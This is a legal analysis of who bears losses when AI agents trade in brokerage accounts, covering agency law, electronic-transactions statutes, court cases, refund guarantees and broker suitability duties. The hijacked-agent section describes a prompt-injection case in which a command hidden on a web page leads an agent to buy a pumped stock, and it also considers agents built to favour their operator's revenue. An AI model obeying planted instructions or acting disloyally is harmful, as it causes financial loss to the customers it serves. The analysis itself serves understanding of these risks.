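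Public and Robinhood both limit their liability "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law," with slight differences in wording. The phrase signals that part of the clause may be unenforceable but doesn't identify which part, and it encourages a court to narrow the clause instead of striking it out. Robinhood's published disclosures for connected agents omit the phrase and put "all risk" on the customer without qualification. The legal limits apply either way, but a customer who believes they bear all the risk may never file a claim.

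## Is a customer bound by a trade the agent got wrong?

A customer is usually bound by a trade the agent got wrong. Disclaimers are part of the reason, but courts also have long-established rules for people who act through someone or something else. Under those rules, the customer would have to accept most mistaken trades even if the brokerage contract never mentioned AI. The customer's best arguments arise when the broker supplied the agent or knew about a limit that the agent broke.

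### How the law treats a human agent

Suppose Ford trades at $10 a share and a customer asks a human assistant to buy $200 worth. The assistant misremembers and orders 200 shares, for $2,000. A court decides who pays by asking what power the assistant had to bind the customer.

*Actual authority* comes from what the customer told the assistant, as a reasonable assistant would understand it. It includes *implied authority*, the power to settle details the customer left open. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail, who may pick the courier if nobody named one. An assistant told to buy $200 of Ford may likewise choose the moment and the type of order, but one who buys 200 shares has gone outside the instruction. Inskip gave Claude this kind of freedom by asking it to choose the expiry date for the USO options. Claude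 picked a poor date, but a human assistant who picked it would have stayed within the instruction.

The customer may still owe the broker the $2,000 under *apparent authority*, which arises from what the customer led the broker to believe. If the customer had told the broker to take orders from the assistant, the broker could reasonably act on them without knowing what the customer and the assistant had privately agreed. The customer chose the assistant and presented the assistant to the broker, so the customer bears the risk that the assistant oversteps.

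A customer can also become bound afterwards by *ratification*, which happens when they learn the material facts of an unauthorised trade and accept it, in words or by keeping the shares. They therefore can't wait to see whether Ford rises before deciding whether to reject the assistant's trade.

An assistant who exceeds their authority must cover the excess. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with a $100 limit who spends $150 owes the other $50. If Ford falls to $9.50 before anyone notices the mistake, the 200 shares lose $100. The customer bears $10 of that loss, for the 20 shares they wanted, and the assistant owes the other $90. If the customer had never vouched for the assistant and so was not bound, the broker could claim from the assistant instead, because agents implicitly promise outsiders that they have the authority they claim.

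### Nobody to send the bill to

When the assistant is a language model, it can't be the party who owes the $90 under the law of agency, because it is not a legal person. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, wrote in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) that "[a]t present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes this sentence and describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense.

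A customer who uses a tool is responsible for what it does. American courts applied this principle to computers decades ago. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a car policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated after an accident. The judges blamed the error on the people who had programmed the computer.

State legislatures later wrote the same result into statute by adopting the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual reviewing it. In their official comments, the commissioners called it a tool despite its name, and reasoned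 that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own.

Two sections apply that idea to contracts. Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or looked at the terms. A customer whose agent bought shares overnight therefore can't escape the contract by proving they were asleep. A court hardly needs these rules if the customer personally approved the order on a screen, as Interactive Brokers' standard link requires.

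A customer would probably fail to avoid a trade by arguing that a language model is no ordinary tool. The commissioners wrote in 1999 that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts free to read the definition accordingly. But they also explained that, when machines make a contract, the necessary intention comes from the decision to program and use them. A customer who links Claude to a funded account has made that decision, however unpredictable Claude turns out to be.

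Federal law supports the state statutes. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) prevents anyone from defeating a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Congress left the rules of attribution to other law. E-SIGN also applies in New York, whose law governs Public's agreement for its own agent.

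Neither statute covers every part of a share trade, because both exclude matters that fall under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of state law on holding and transferring securities. Under Article 8, an instruction to transfer shares out of an account is effective if the account holder gave it, if someone with power under agency law gave it, or if the account holder later ratified it. A court that regards the program as the customer's instrument would treat the instruction as the customer's own. The test helps customers much more when an outsider gave the instruction, which the section on hijacked agents covers.

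### What the broker could see

Even when an order counts as the customer's act, its effect under section 9(b) of UETA depends on the surrounding circumstances, including what the parties had agreed. If the customer set limits on the agent, that effect depends largely on where they set them.

Suppose a customer tells Claude never to spend more than $200 on one trade, and Claude orders 200 shares for $2,000. The broker receives only the order, through a connection the customer authorised, and has no reason to doubt it. But if the customer had also set a $200 cap in the broker's own app, as Webull allows, and the broker's systems still let the order through, the broker would have acted against an instruction it had received. The customer could then argue that the broker had no authority to carry out the trade. The customer has a real claim against the broker only if the limit was set in the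 app.

When the broker supplies the agent, the broker receives the instruction directly from the customer. If the customer types "buy $200 of Ford" into the broker's app and the broker's software orders 200 shares, the broker can't say it relied on the customer's assistant. A stockbroker who mishears a client over the phone and places the wrong order has exceeded the client's authority, and the firm has to make good the loss unless the client ratifies the trade. Although the software is not a legal agent, the broker is, and the customer would argue that the firm has merely replaced the stockbroker with software.

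Courts have begun to accept that a company can act as someone's agent through its software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday had acted as the agent of employers that used its AI tools to screen applicants. The ruling was an early-stage decision on discrimination law, so it offers only modest support in a trading case.

Brokers answer that the customer is the one using the tool, because the customer names the agent, funds it and sets its strategy. UETA supports both sides, because the commissioners wrote that a record belongs to the person "operating or programing the machine," and with a broker-supplied agent these are different people. Public's exclusion for the tool's "interpretations" would matter only if Public might otherwise be responsible for them.

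In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the bereavement discount after they travelled, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to keep its website accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

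The Air Canada case helps a customer whose broker's agent misreported a price or a balance. It helps less when the agent had the facts right but sent the wrong order. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court. Air Canada also never submitted as evidence the contract terms it said protected it, whereas a broker would submit its own.

### Can the customer call it an error?

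Section 10 of UETA deals with mistakes, and the commissioners gave the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own computer changes the number to 1,000. But the part of the rule that lets a consumer escape such an order covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. It does not apply when Claude, acting as the customer's own agent, misreads an instruction, because the individual has made no error.

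A customer who typed $2,000 instead of $200 into the broker's own agent would have a stronger case. If the agent offered no chance to correct the mistake, the customer could cancel by giving prompt notice, returning what they received and taking no benefit from it. No contract can remove this right, as the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes shows. But the customer loses the right if the agent provides a confirmation screen. They also lose it if the value of what they bought changes, because the commissioners thought that a buyer cannot properly return something whose price has moved. Share prices move all day, so the right is nearly useless to an investor.

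Section 10 also covers checks that both sides have agreed to use. If one side follows the agreed check and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can cancel an order that the check would have caught. If a customer has turned approvals on and the broker's system sends an order without asking, the customer could argue that the approval step was such a check and that the broker skipped it. Unlike the rule on typing errors, however, this rule can be overridden by contract, and Robinhood's testing agreement contained a term that would do so.

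The general law of mistake covers everything else. American courts may release someone from a contract made by mistake if the mistake was serious and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. They refuse if the mistaken person had accepted the risk, and Robinhood would read its "all risk" disclosure as showing that the customer had.

The answer also depends on whom the customer asks to undo the trade or cover the loss. On an exchange, the seller of the extra 180 Ford shares is a stranger who got the going price and had no reason to suspect a mistake. US exchanges can cancel trades that resulted from an obvious error, but the test in their guidelines is whether the price was far from the recent market. A purchase of too many shares at an ordinary price will stand, and the customer can only sell the extra shares and try to recover the loss from someone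 else.

### When both sides were machines

The fullest judgment on a trade that computers got wrong is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from Singapore's highest court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market on it, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers always had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices. The program stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the exchange ran out of offers.

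Quoine's software then wrongly concluded that two customers who had traded on borrowed ether could not repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, was almost the only seller left. Its software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few orders to calculate a price, so the two customers paid roughly 250 times the usual rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

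B2C2 won by four judges to one. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and the court found that a separate notice about cancelling trades at an "aberrant value" had never become part of the contract. Quoine also argued that its two customers had bought by mistake. The majority replied that both programs had done what their programmers intended. The customers had misjudged how reliable the exchange was, which was not a mistake about the terms of the sale.

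The court still had to decide whose knowledge of a mistake counted in a trade between machines. It considered what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the trade, and what anyone running the program during that period knew. B2C2 would have lost if its director, Maxime Boonen, had written the software expecting that only a mistaken buyer would ever pay 10 bitcoin and intending to profit from the mistake. The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm in highly unusual conditions.

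Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and pointed to B2C2's own email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown." He thought a windfall that everyone immediately recognises as the result of a malfunction should be returned, provided that no innocent third party loses by it. He thought this would apply even if Quoine had not been careless, for example if a mouse had chewed through the cable that carried the prices.

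The majority limited its reasoning to *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Trading agents built on language models can give different outputs for the same input, as the repeated trials by Barton and colleagues showed, and no programmer at Anthropic decides what an agent will pay for Ford shares. The trial judge had said that the law might need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own." The closest substitute for the programmer is probably the customer, who gave the instructions and may have learned of a problem while the agent was running. A customer who told an agent to look for other people's malfunctions and trade against them could then lose the profits.

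Mance's approach is more favorable to the victims of an error, but it would not help the Ford customer, since a purchase of 200 shares at $10 would not look strange to anyone. It would help a customer whose agent had bought a share at 250 times its price. Quoine's defeat also suggests that a broker that cancels a customer's mistaken trade without a clear contractual right to do so may end up owing the money to whoever was on the other side.

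In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a rule closer to Mance's view in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Like UETA, the model law attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it. But the other party cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. This exception would have given Quoine a much better argument.

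A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and even then this one would help few customers of trading agents. A connected agent's broker would rarely have reason to know that the customer didn't expect an order for 200 shares, though a $200,000 order from an account that normally trades $200 might alert it. A customer who accepted a broker's warning about misreadings can also hardly say that one was unexpected.

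### Should software count as an agent after all?

Some scholars think the old rules for human agents would work better than the rule for tools. Solowey argued in a 2023 essay for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, that agency law can identify who is responsible for financial software without new legislation. If a developer advertised its model as an investment adviser, a user could reasonably think the model's job included giving advice, and the developer should be liable for bad advice. If the developer called the model an experiment and warned against using it for investing, the developer's liability would shrink. A user who gave the model the job anyway could treat the model as owing a duty of loyalty and care.

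Solowey answered the *Restatement*'s position that programs cannot be agents by pointing out that the law already treats companies as persons and that nineteenth-century maritime courts allowed claims against ships. But a company has assets, and a court could seize a ship and sell it to pay the claim, while seizing a copy of a language model would give the customer nothing. Solowey conceded that recovering money from a program was "fairly impossible" at the time, but imagined programs that might one day hold funds. Some now do, but those funds may offer a claimant little security. One such agent, Lobstar Wilde, gave away its whole stock of tokens by accident.

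Solowey also proposed that a user could undo trades an agent made in breach of its duties. But agency law ordinarily protects a counterparty who dealt with the agent in good faith, so treating the program as an agent would not give the Ford customer a right to return the shares.

Kolt doubts that agency law would work on software. People control human agents by paying them, watching them and suing them, but a program doesn't want a bonus or fear a lawsuit, and it can act faster than anyone can watch. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the debate, lists further problems that Kolt raises, including how hard it is to establish what an AI agent knows and how much discretion the user meant to give it. Kolt also quotes critics who go further. Bayern argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected acts by algorithms, and Bellia argues that calling bots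 agents with actual authority would make the relationship unrecognisable.

Riedl and Desai take a position between the two. In an earlier article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), they rejected applying the doctrine directly and instead treated it as a list of harms that designers should prevent. For investors, the most useful item on the list is disloyalty. Their example is a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company running the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The buyer, who had set a $500 limit, may never find out. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but a program has no such duty.

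The same thing could happen in a brokerage account. The company that deploys a model can give it standing instructions, which usually take priority over the user's. A broker that earns money on each order has a reason to want its agent to trade often. Nobody has shown that any broker instructs its agent to do this, but a customer would find it hard to discover. Under the rule that treats the agent as the customer's tool, the customer would bear the resulting losses.

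Riedl and Desai are less worried about honest mistakes, partly because a bank or card company can often reverse a mistaken online purchase. A card company can refund a wrong purchase and take the money back from the shop, but a broker has no similar way to recover money from whoever sold the customer 180 unwanted Ford shares.

The two camps disagree most about whether treating the program as a legal agent would change who pays. It would change little when customers connect the agent themselves, because they would still be bound to the broker and would gain only a claim against a program with no money. The label matters more when a company runs the agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes one scholar's proposal to recognise programs as agents and to identify the person behind them by involvement, supervision and direct control. That test would usually make customers responsible for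 agents they had connected themselves, but it could make a broker responsible for an agent it supplies and runs, such as Public's.

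## Who pays when someone hijacks the agent?

A customer usually bears the cost of an agent's own mistake because the customer chose the agent, linked it to the account and gave it a job. When an outsider hijacks the agent, the customer has done the same things, but the outsider decides what to buy.

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agent account, turns approvals off and asks Claude to trade on news about small companies. An attacker has bought shares in a thinly traded company at $1 each and hidden a command on a web page, telling any AI model that reads the page to buy the same shares. Claude follows the command and spends the whole $5,000 at $2 a share. The attacker sells, the price falls back to $1, and the customer has lost $2,500. The broker received only an ordinary order over a connection the customer had authorised.

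The attacker needs a scheme like this because the functions Robinhood lists for connected agents include placing orders but not transferring money out of the account. Thieves who steal passwords already use the method. In 2025 Japan's Financial Services Agency warned of break-ins in which thieves sold the shares in customers' brokerage accounts and used the proceeds to buy thinly traded stocks.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents that handle money, calls a trade unauthorised when a planted instruction triggers it. Whether the purchase is unauthorised in law is less certain, because the word means different things in the rules on bank transfers, the rules on shares held at a broker, and brokers' own refund promises.

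### The cap on bank losses

If a thief takes money from a bank account electronically, the bank bears most of the loss. Congress set this rule in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation E. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits on the customer's share, which depend on how quickly the customer reports the loss or theft of an "access device," such as a card, code or other means of getting into the account. A customer who reports within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50, and one who reports later owes at most $500. The customer's liability is uncapped only for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft, and only if the bank shows that an earlier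 report would have prevented them.

In one of Benton's examples, a thief steals a debit card on Monday and the customer finds out the same day. The thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, and the customer tells the bank on Friday. The customer owes $150, which is $50 of the first theft plus all of the second, because a prompt report would have stopped the second. Writing the PIN on the card would not increase that amount, and no contract can raise the limit. If the same rule covered agents' trades, a broker could not use a clause like Robinhood's "all risk" to charge a customer for an unauthorised trade.

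But Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.3 Coverage* gives the example of a telephone order to a stockbroker, and an agent's order is the same kind of transaction. The customer who lost $2,500 therefore gets no cap on the loss, however quickly they report it.

Whether the exclusion covers crypto is less clear. Robinhood sells crypto through an affiliate that holds a New York virtual currency licence and is not the group's registered broker, so the exclusion would apply only if the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, "regulates" the coin. Lawyers could argue about that for most coins.

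Even when Regulation E covers a transfer, one made by a hijacked agent is hard to classify. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives an access device to someone such as a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If someone gets the device from the consumer by fraud or robbery, the transfer is unauthorised and the cap on the consumer's liability applies.

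A hijacked agent doesn't quite match the untrustworthy relative, which a bank would cite, or the fraud, which the customer would cite. The attacker never had the access device and only steered software that did, and the software is not a "person" to whom the consumer could have given anything. A bank could even argue that the customer made the transfer alone, using a faulty tool. The customer has a better reply if the bank supplied the agent, because consumers owe nothing for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by a bank's own employee, and the bank's software would be doing the employee's job.

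A customer's protection can depend more on what the hijacked agent buys than on how it was hijacked. *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases* (Alger, 2026) reports that in the same week Robinhood opened trading to agents, it launched a credit card they can use. Regulation Z, the credit card equivalent of Regulation E, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks' own rules usually reduce it to nothing. If a planted command makes the agent buy $2,500 of headphones, the customer can at least argue for a refund under those rules, but the rules do not cover a $2,500 loss on a worthless share.

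### Getting the shares back

State law offers more help when a hijacker sells shares the customer holds through a broker, as most investors do. Under section 8-507 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a broker that transfers a customer's shares on an "ineffective" order must put them back and pay any dividends the customer missed, or pay damages. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Duty of Securities Intermediary to Comply with Entitlement Order* is a typical version. The customer does not have to prove that the broker was careless, but the broker's terms still matter because a contract can change much of Article 8.

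Suppose a planted command makes the agent sell the attacker 100 shares for $8 each when they are worth $10. According to the official comments on the section, reprinted in the D.C. Code (1997), Article 8 "deals with the settlement of securities trades, not the trades." An order to sell is part of the trade, but it ordinarily implies an instruction to deliver the shares a business day later, and that instruction falls under Article 8. If nobody with authority gave the order to sell, the delivery instruction was unauthorized too, and the broker would have to restore the 100 shares. If the price had risen to $12 by then, the customer would get back shares worth $1,200 and would presumably have to return the $800 from the sale.

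A broker would object that the customer is really complaining about the trade. The customer has the better argument, because the comments' examples of excluded disputes involve genuine orders that a broker carried out too slowly or incorrectly.

A hijacked purchase is different because no shares leave the account. The customer loses cash, which is not ordinarily a "financial asset" under Article 8, although the customer and broker can agree to treat it as one. The customer in the first example would therefore get nothing under section 8-507. But if the agent had raised the $5,000 by selling the customer's Ford shares, the customer could ask for those shares back. Whether the customer has a claim therefore depends, arbitrarily, on whether their savings were in cash or shares.

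After a hijacked sale, the customer still has to show that the order was ineffective. Besides the tests of authority and ratification described earlier, section 8-107 (*Whether indorsement, instruction, or entitlement order is effective* in the D.C. Code) makes an order effective if the customer is "precluded" from denying it. The customer would argue that the order came from a stranger, and the broker would argue that it came from the customer's own tool, or that a customer who let an agent read the open web and trade without approval has lost the right to deny the order.

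Treating the software as a legal agent, as some scholars propose, would hurt the customer here. Under section 8-107, a representative's order is effective even if it breaches the representative's duty, because lawmakers did not want brokers and buyers to have to investigate every representative's conduct. A hijacked agent that counted as a representative could therefore give effective orders while ignoring all of the customer's instructions. According to the official comments, Article 8 also leaves the risk of fraudulent orders mostly to other law, so a court would probably have to go back to agency and contract law.

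Customers have more protection if the money leaves by wire. LexBlog's *When Can Futures Commission Merchants and Broker-Dealers Be Deemed Banks* (2019) describes *Whitaker v. Wedbush Securities*, in which a hacker got into a customer's computer system, posed as the customer and got the firm to wire money from the customer's trading accounts to the hacker's bank account. Under Article 4A of the same code, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised wire unless it followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. The firm argued that it was not a bank, but in 2020 the Illinois Supreme Court held that it was one for this purpose. The ruling does not help a customer whose cash went into a bad share, because buying shares is not a wire transfer.

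### Refund promises, breach notices and insurance

Most people whose passwords are stolen never need these statutes, because brokers voluntarily promise refunds. Charles Schwab and Fidelity publish such guarantees. Robinhood's *Security guarantee* reimburses eligible customers for direct losses from unauthorised activity, including cash, securities and crypto.

The guarantee does not mention AI agents, but several of its conditions could exclude trades made by one. If customers "give someone the authority to execute transactions" on their account, Robinhood may treat the transactions that follow as authorised. It also refuses refunds to customers whose own actions "facilitated or enabled" the unauthorised activity. Anyone who opens an agent account accepts that they are authorising outside AI agents to trade in it. Together, these terms would let Robinhood treat every trade by a connected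 agent as authorised, even if the agent had been hijacked.

A customer could answer that "someone" means a person, and that they gave authority to Claude, not to whoever wrote the web page. Robinhood also invited them to connect the agent, so it would be odd if accepting cancelled the guarantee. The exclusions fit a broker-supplied agent less well, because its user has not shared a login or linked an outside program. Still, under the guarantee Robinhood "may" consider such activity authorised, so the company that would have to pay makes the first decision.

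Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule, requires brokers to protect customers' personal data. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) explains that under recent amendments a firm must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their data, even if the breach happened at a vendor. Larger firms had to comply by December 2025 and smaller ones by June 2026.

Under this rule a customer gets a warning but no refund, and courts have generally not let customers sue under it. It probably does not apply if the planted command places an order without exposing data. It could matter if the attacker makes the agent reveal what it can see. At Robinhood, that includes the account numbers and transactions of all the customer's accounts. If the broker supplies the agent, the company that runs the model handles data for the broker and looks like one of its vendors. If the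 customer connects an outside agent, the customer chose that company, and Robinhood tells customers that it no longer protects data they share with that company.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) does not insure accounts against losses like these, though many investors assume it does. SIPC, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created, protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. Finder explains that it does not cover falls in value or trades the customer did not intend at a firm that is still solvent. A customer whose agent was hijacked would need SIPC only if the broker owed them shares and failed before returning them. Crypto held through Robinhood's affiliate has no SIPC protection even then.

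### Stolen passwords and planted instructions

When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the answer is fairly settled. A customer who reports the break-in promptly and did not share the password can normally expect a refund under the broker's guarantee. The thief had no authority, and the customer never told the broker to trust the thief. The break-in also usually leaves traces, such as a new device or an unfamiliar location.

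A planted instruction leaves none of those traces, because the order comes from the usual agent over the usual connection. Ordinary fraud checks may not help either, since banks often flag transactions that start far from a customer's home, and an AI agent may run on a server hundreds of miles away every day. The best evidence of the attack is the text the agent read. A broker whose customer uses a connected agent never receives that text, and the attacker can delete the original page within minutes. Even brokers that supply the agent may not have to keep a copy. Saurack notes that neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether firms must preserve AI prompts and outputs as records.

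Older law suggests two comparisons. If a burglar places an order from a customer's phone, the customer did not authorise the trade. But suppose the customer has told the broker to take orders from an assistant, and the assistant places one in good faith after receiving a forged note in the customer's name. Because the broker had good reason to trust the assistant, the customer is probably bound by the trade and has to pursue the forger for the loss.

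A planted command works like the forged note, but the law treats the software as a tool, like the phone. That rule usually leaves customers with the cost of the software's errors, though it may help them when an outsider takes control of it. The comparison with the phone is weaker because the customer deliberately set the agent to read pages that strangers write, while the burglar had to break in. No reported American decision appears to have settled which comparison fits a brokerage trade.

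The customer has a much weaker case if the attacker plants false news instead of a command, because the agent is still following the customer's instructions. The trade is authorised, and the customer's claim is against whoever invented the story. Fabricated news was also far more effective than planted commands in the tests described earlier.

### With approvals off, and with approvals on

If the customer turned off approvals, a broker will say that this removed the check most likely to have stopped the trade, and that the customer had been warned the agent could then trade without asking. The broker could not see the web page or the agent's reasoning. The customer decided what the agent would read and told the broker to accept its orders, so the customer should bear the risk that somebody would fool the agent.

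The customer will say that they gave the agent permission to trade for them, not for a stranger. Planted instructions were also a well-known weakness of language models before any broker opened its accounts to agents, so the broker could have prepared for them. The customer's best point may be that only the broker can see the pattern across accounts. If one web page hijacks 500 accounts, each customer sees a single odd purchase, but the broker receives 500 orders for an obscure share within minutes.

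With a connected agent, the broker probably wins this argument unless it missed a pattern like that. The case is much closer when the broker supplies the agent, because the broker picked the models and built the tools the agent reads through. Under the agreement for Robinhood's employee test, for instance, the company approved the outside data and tool packs that testers could add but did not independently verify their content. If the attacker's command arrived in an approved pack, Robinhood could hardly blame the customer for exposing the agent to it.

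With approvals on, the outcome depends on what the customer saw. Suppose the screen correctly showed 2,500 shares of the obscure company at $2, and the customer tapped "approve" because the agent passed on a persuasive reason from the attacker. A person tricked into a deal by a third party is generally still bound by it if the other side acted in good faith and gave value. Robinhood's guarantee also treats activity that the customer initiates as authorised, and banks often take a similar view when a scammer persuades a customer to send money. Someone who approves a hijacked trade may therefore have a worse claim than someone who never saw it, although the approval screen will also stop many such trades.

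The customer's case is strongest when approvals were turned on but the trade went through without one, or when the order that reached the market differed from the one on the screen. Nobody with authority agreed to that trade, and the broker ran the approval check. Robinhood's testing agreement put even this risk on the tester, but a broker would struggle to defend such a term against customers who paid for a finished product or relied on its advertised safeguards.

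### The same dispute in payments

Banks face the same problem with agents that shop and pay bills. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group for retail banks, warns of an "access device trap." A customer who shares a login or an API key (a code that lets one program into another) may count as having handed over an access device, and could then owe the full amount if the agent exceeds its authority. The association leaves open what happens when an attacker has compromised the agent.

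The banks also worry about their own losses. Customers will probably ask their bank for a refund no matter who was at fault, and the bank may have to prove that the customer authorised a payment made by software it cannot inspect. Some people at the meeting argued that banks should not be liable for AI incidents if they didn't know that another company was using an agent. That proposal would save the association's members money, but the difficulty is real, and brokers face it too when customers connect outside agents.

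The association thinks that new federal rules are unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests that companies could write shared private rules, as the card networks did when they promised cardholders zero liability for fraud to persuade people to use cards. The networks fund that promise through fees on merchants, but brokers have no merchants to charge, so they would have to fund a similar promise for hijacked agents from their own revenue. They might be able to afford it for now, since agent accounts still hold little money and brokers already cover losses from stolen passwords this way.

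## What does the broker owe when an agent picks the trades?

Brokers must follow securities rules whether or not they promise refunds. Some of these rules apply to every order, whether a person or a program sent it, while others apply only when the broker recommends a trade. The recommendation rules could help customers most, because they concern whether the trade was sensible. Whether those rules cover an AI agent depends on a test that regulators wrote in 2001 for brokers' websites.

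### The duties that come with a recommendation

For years the main protection was *suitability*, the idea that a broker should recommend only investments that fit the customer. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* divides it into three duties. *Reasonable-basis suitability* requires the broker to understand an investment well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. *Customer-specific suitability* requires that the investment suit the particular customer, given their age, finances, experience, goals and risk tolerance. *Quantitative suitability* requires that a series of recommended trades not be excessive, even if each trade would be fine alone.

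A human broker who recommended Inskip's bet on the oil fund could have broken any of the three. A broker who recommended the later expiry date without realizing that it would pay less if the fund hit its target might not have understood the trade. Recommending it to a retired customer who could not afford to lose $280 would have ignored the customer's situation, and recommending a new spread every morning would probably have been too much trading.

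Rule 2111 now applies mainly to institutions and businesses, because on 30 June 2020 Regulation Best Interest replaced it for people who use a recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The current text, *Regulation best interest* in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), contains four obligations. The *disclosure obligation* requires the broker to describe its fees, services and conflicts of interest in writing. The *care obligation* keeps the three suitability duties almost unchanged and adds that the broker may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. The *conflict of interest obligation* requires written policies for disclosing or removing conflicts, and the *compliance obligation* requires written policies for following the rest of the rule.

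The SEC's guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), explains that a broker should also consider the reasonable alternatives it offers. Regulators judge the broker's care as of the moment of the recommendation, not in hindsight. A customer therefore has to show that the broker had no good reason to believe in the trade at that time, and cannot prove a breach by pointing to the loss.

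The rules on conflicts of interest fit software poorly. A broker must *mitigate* a conflict (reduce its effect) when it gives one of the broker's human staff an incentive to put the firm first. The broker only has to disclose most other conflicts. Suppose a broker earns money on each order and writes standing instructions that encourage its agent to trade often. No salesperson would have an incentive to push trades, so the duty to mitigate might not apply. The customer would then have to rely on the care obligation, which forbids recommendations that put the firm's revenue first.

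The care obligation's limit on excessive trading could matter a great deal for agents. FINRA considers factors such as *turnover*, the value of a year's purchases divided by the average value of the account, and the *cost-equity ratio*, a year's costs as a share of the account. Regulators and courts have often treated a turnover above six, or costs above 20%, as a sign of excessive trading. Robinhood's agent accounts had traded about $1.6 billion by early November and held about $250 million. Customers have to buy before they can sell, so at least half of the trading was probably purchases. That gives a turnover of more than three in a little over five months, or about seven a year. The true figure is higher because the accounts started empty.

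The turnover guideline of six comes from a time when every trade cost a commission, so the same turnover does less harm at Robinhood. But other costs can take a large share of a small account. A data subscription at $10 a month would use up 9.6% a year of an account holding $1,250, which is roughly the average. Neither the turnover nor these costs break the rule unless the broker recommended the trades.

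### When does software make a recommendation?

The test for a recommendation comes from *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), issued by the National Association of Securities Dealers, which became part of FINRA in 2007. The test is whether a customer would reasonably view a communication as a "call to action," given its content, context and presentation. The broker's intent does not settle the matter. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. The SEC uses the same factors for Regulation Best Interest, and neither regulator has set a bright-line rule.

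NASD illustrated the test with online tools of the time, most of which have a close equivalent in a trading agent.

| Online tool in 2001 | Usually a recommendation? | Closest thing an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Library of research, news and prices that customers look through | No | Looks up a price or a news story on request |
| Search tool that screens a wide range of shares by objective criteria | No | Lists every carmaker whose earnings grew 25% |
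| Alerts that the customer asked for | No | Reports that Ford has fallen below $10 |
| Pop-up urging a particular customer to buy a share | Yes | Proposes a share the customer never mentioned |
| Tool that asks about goals, finances and risk, then lists shares to buy | Yes | Picks shares for a customer who has described their goals |
| Software that studies a customer's activity and sends suggestions | Yes | Reads the account history and proposes a trade |

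NASD also said that a tool makes no recommendation when it suggests holding 60% in shares and 40% in bonds and cash, but if it goes on to list particular shares to buy, the steps together may amount to one. Conversations with an agent often develop this way, from a general question about retirement savings to a specific order. NASD told brokers to review unrequested messages in the same way whether an employee's decision or a computer program triggered them.

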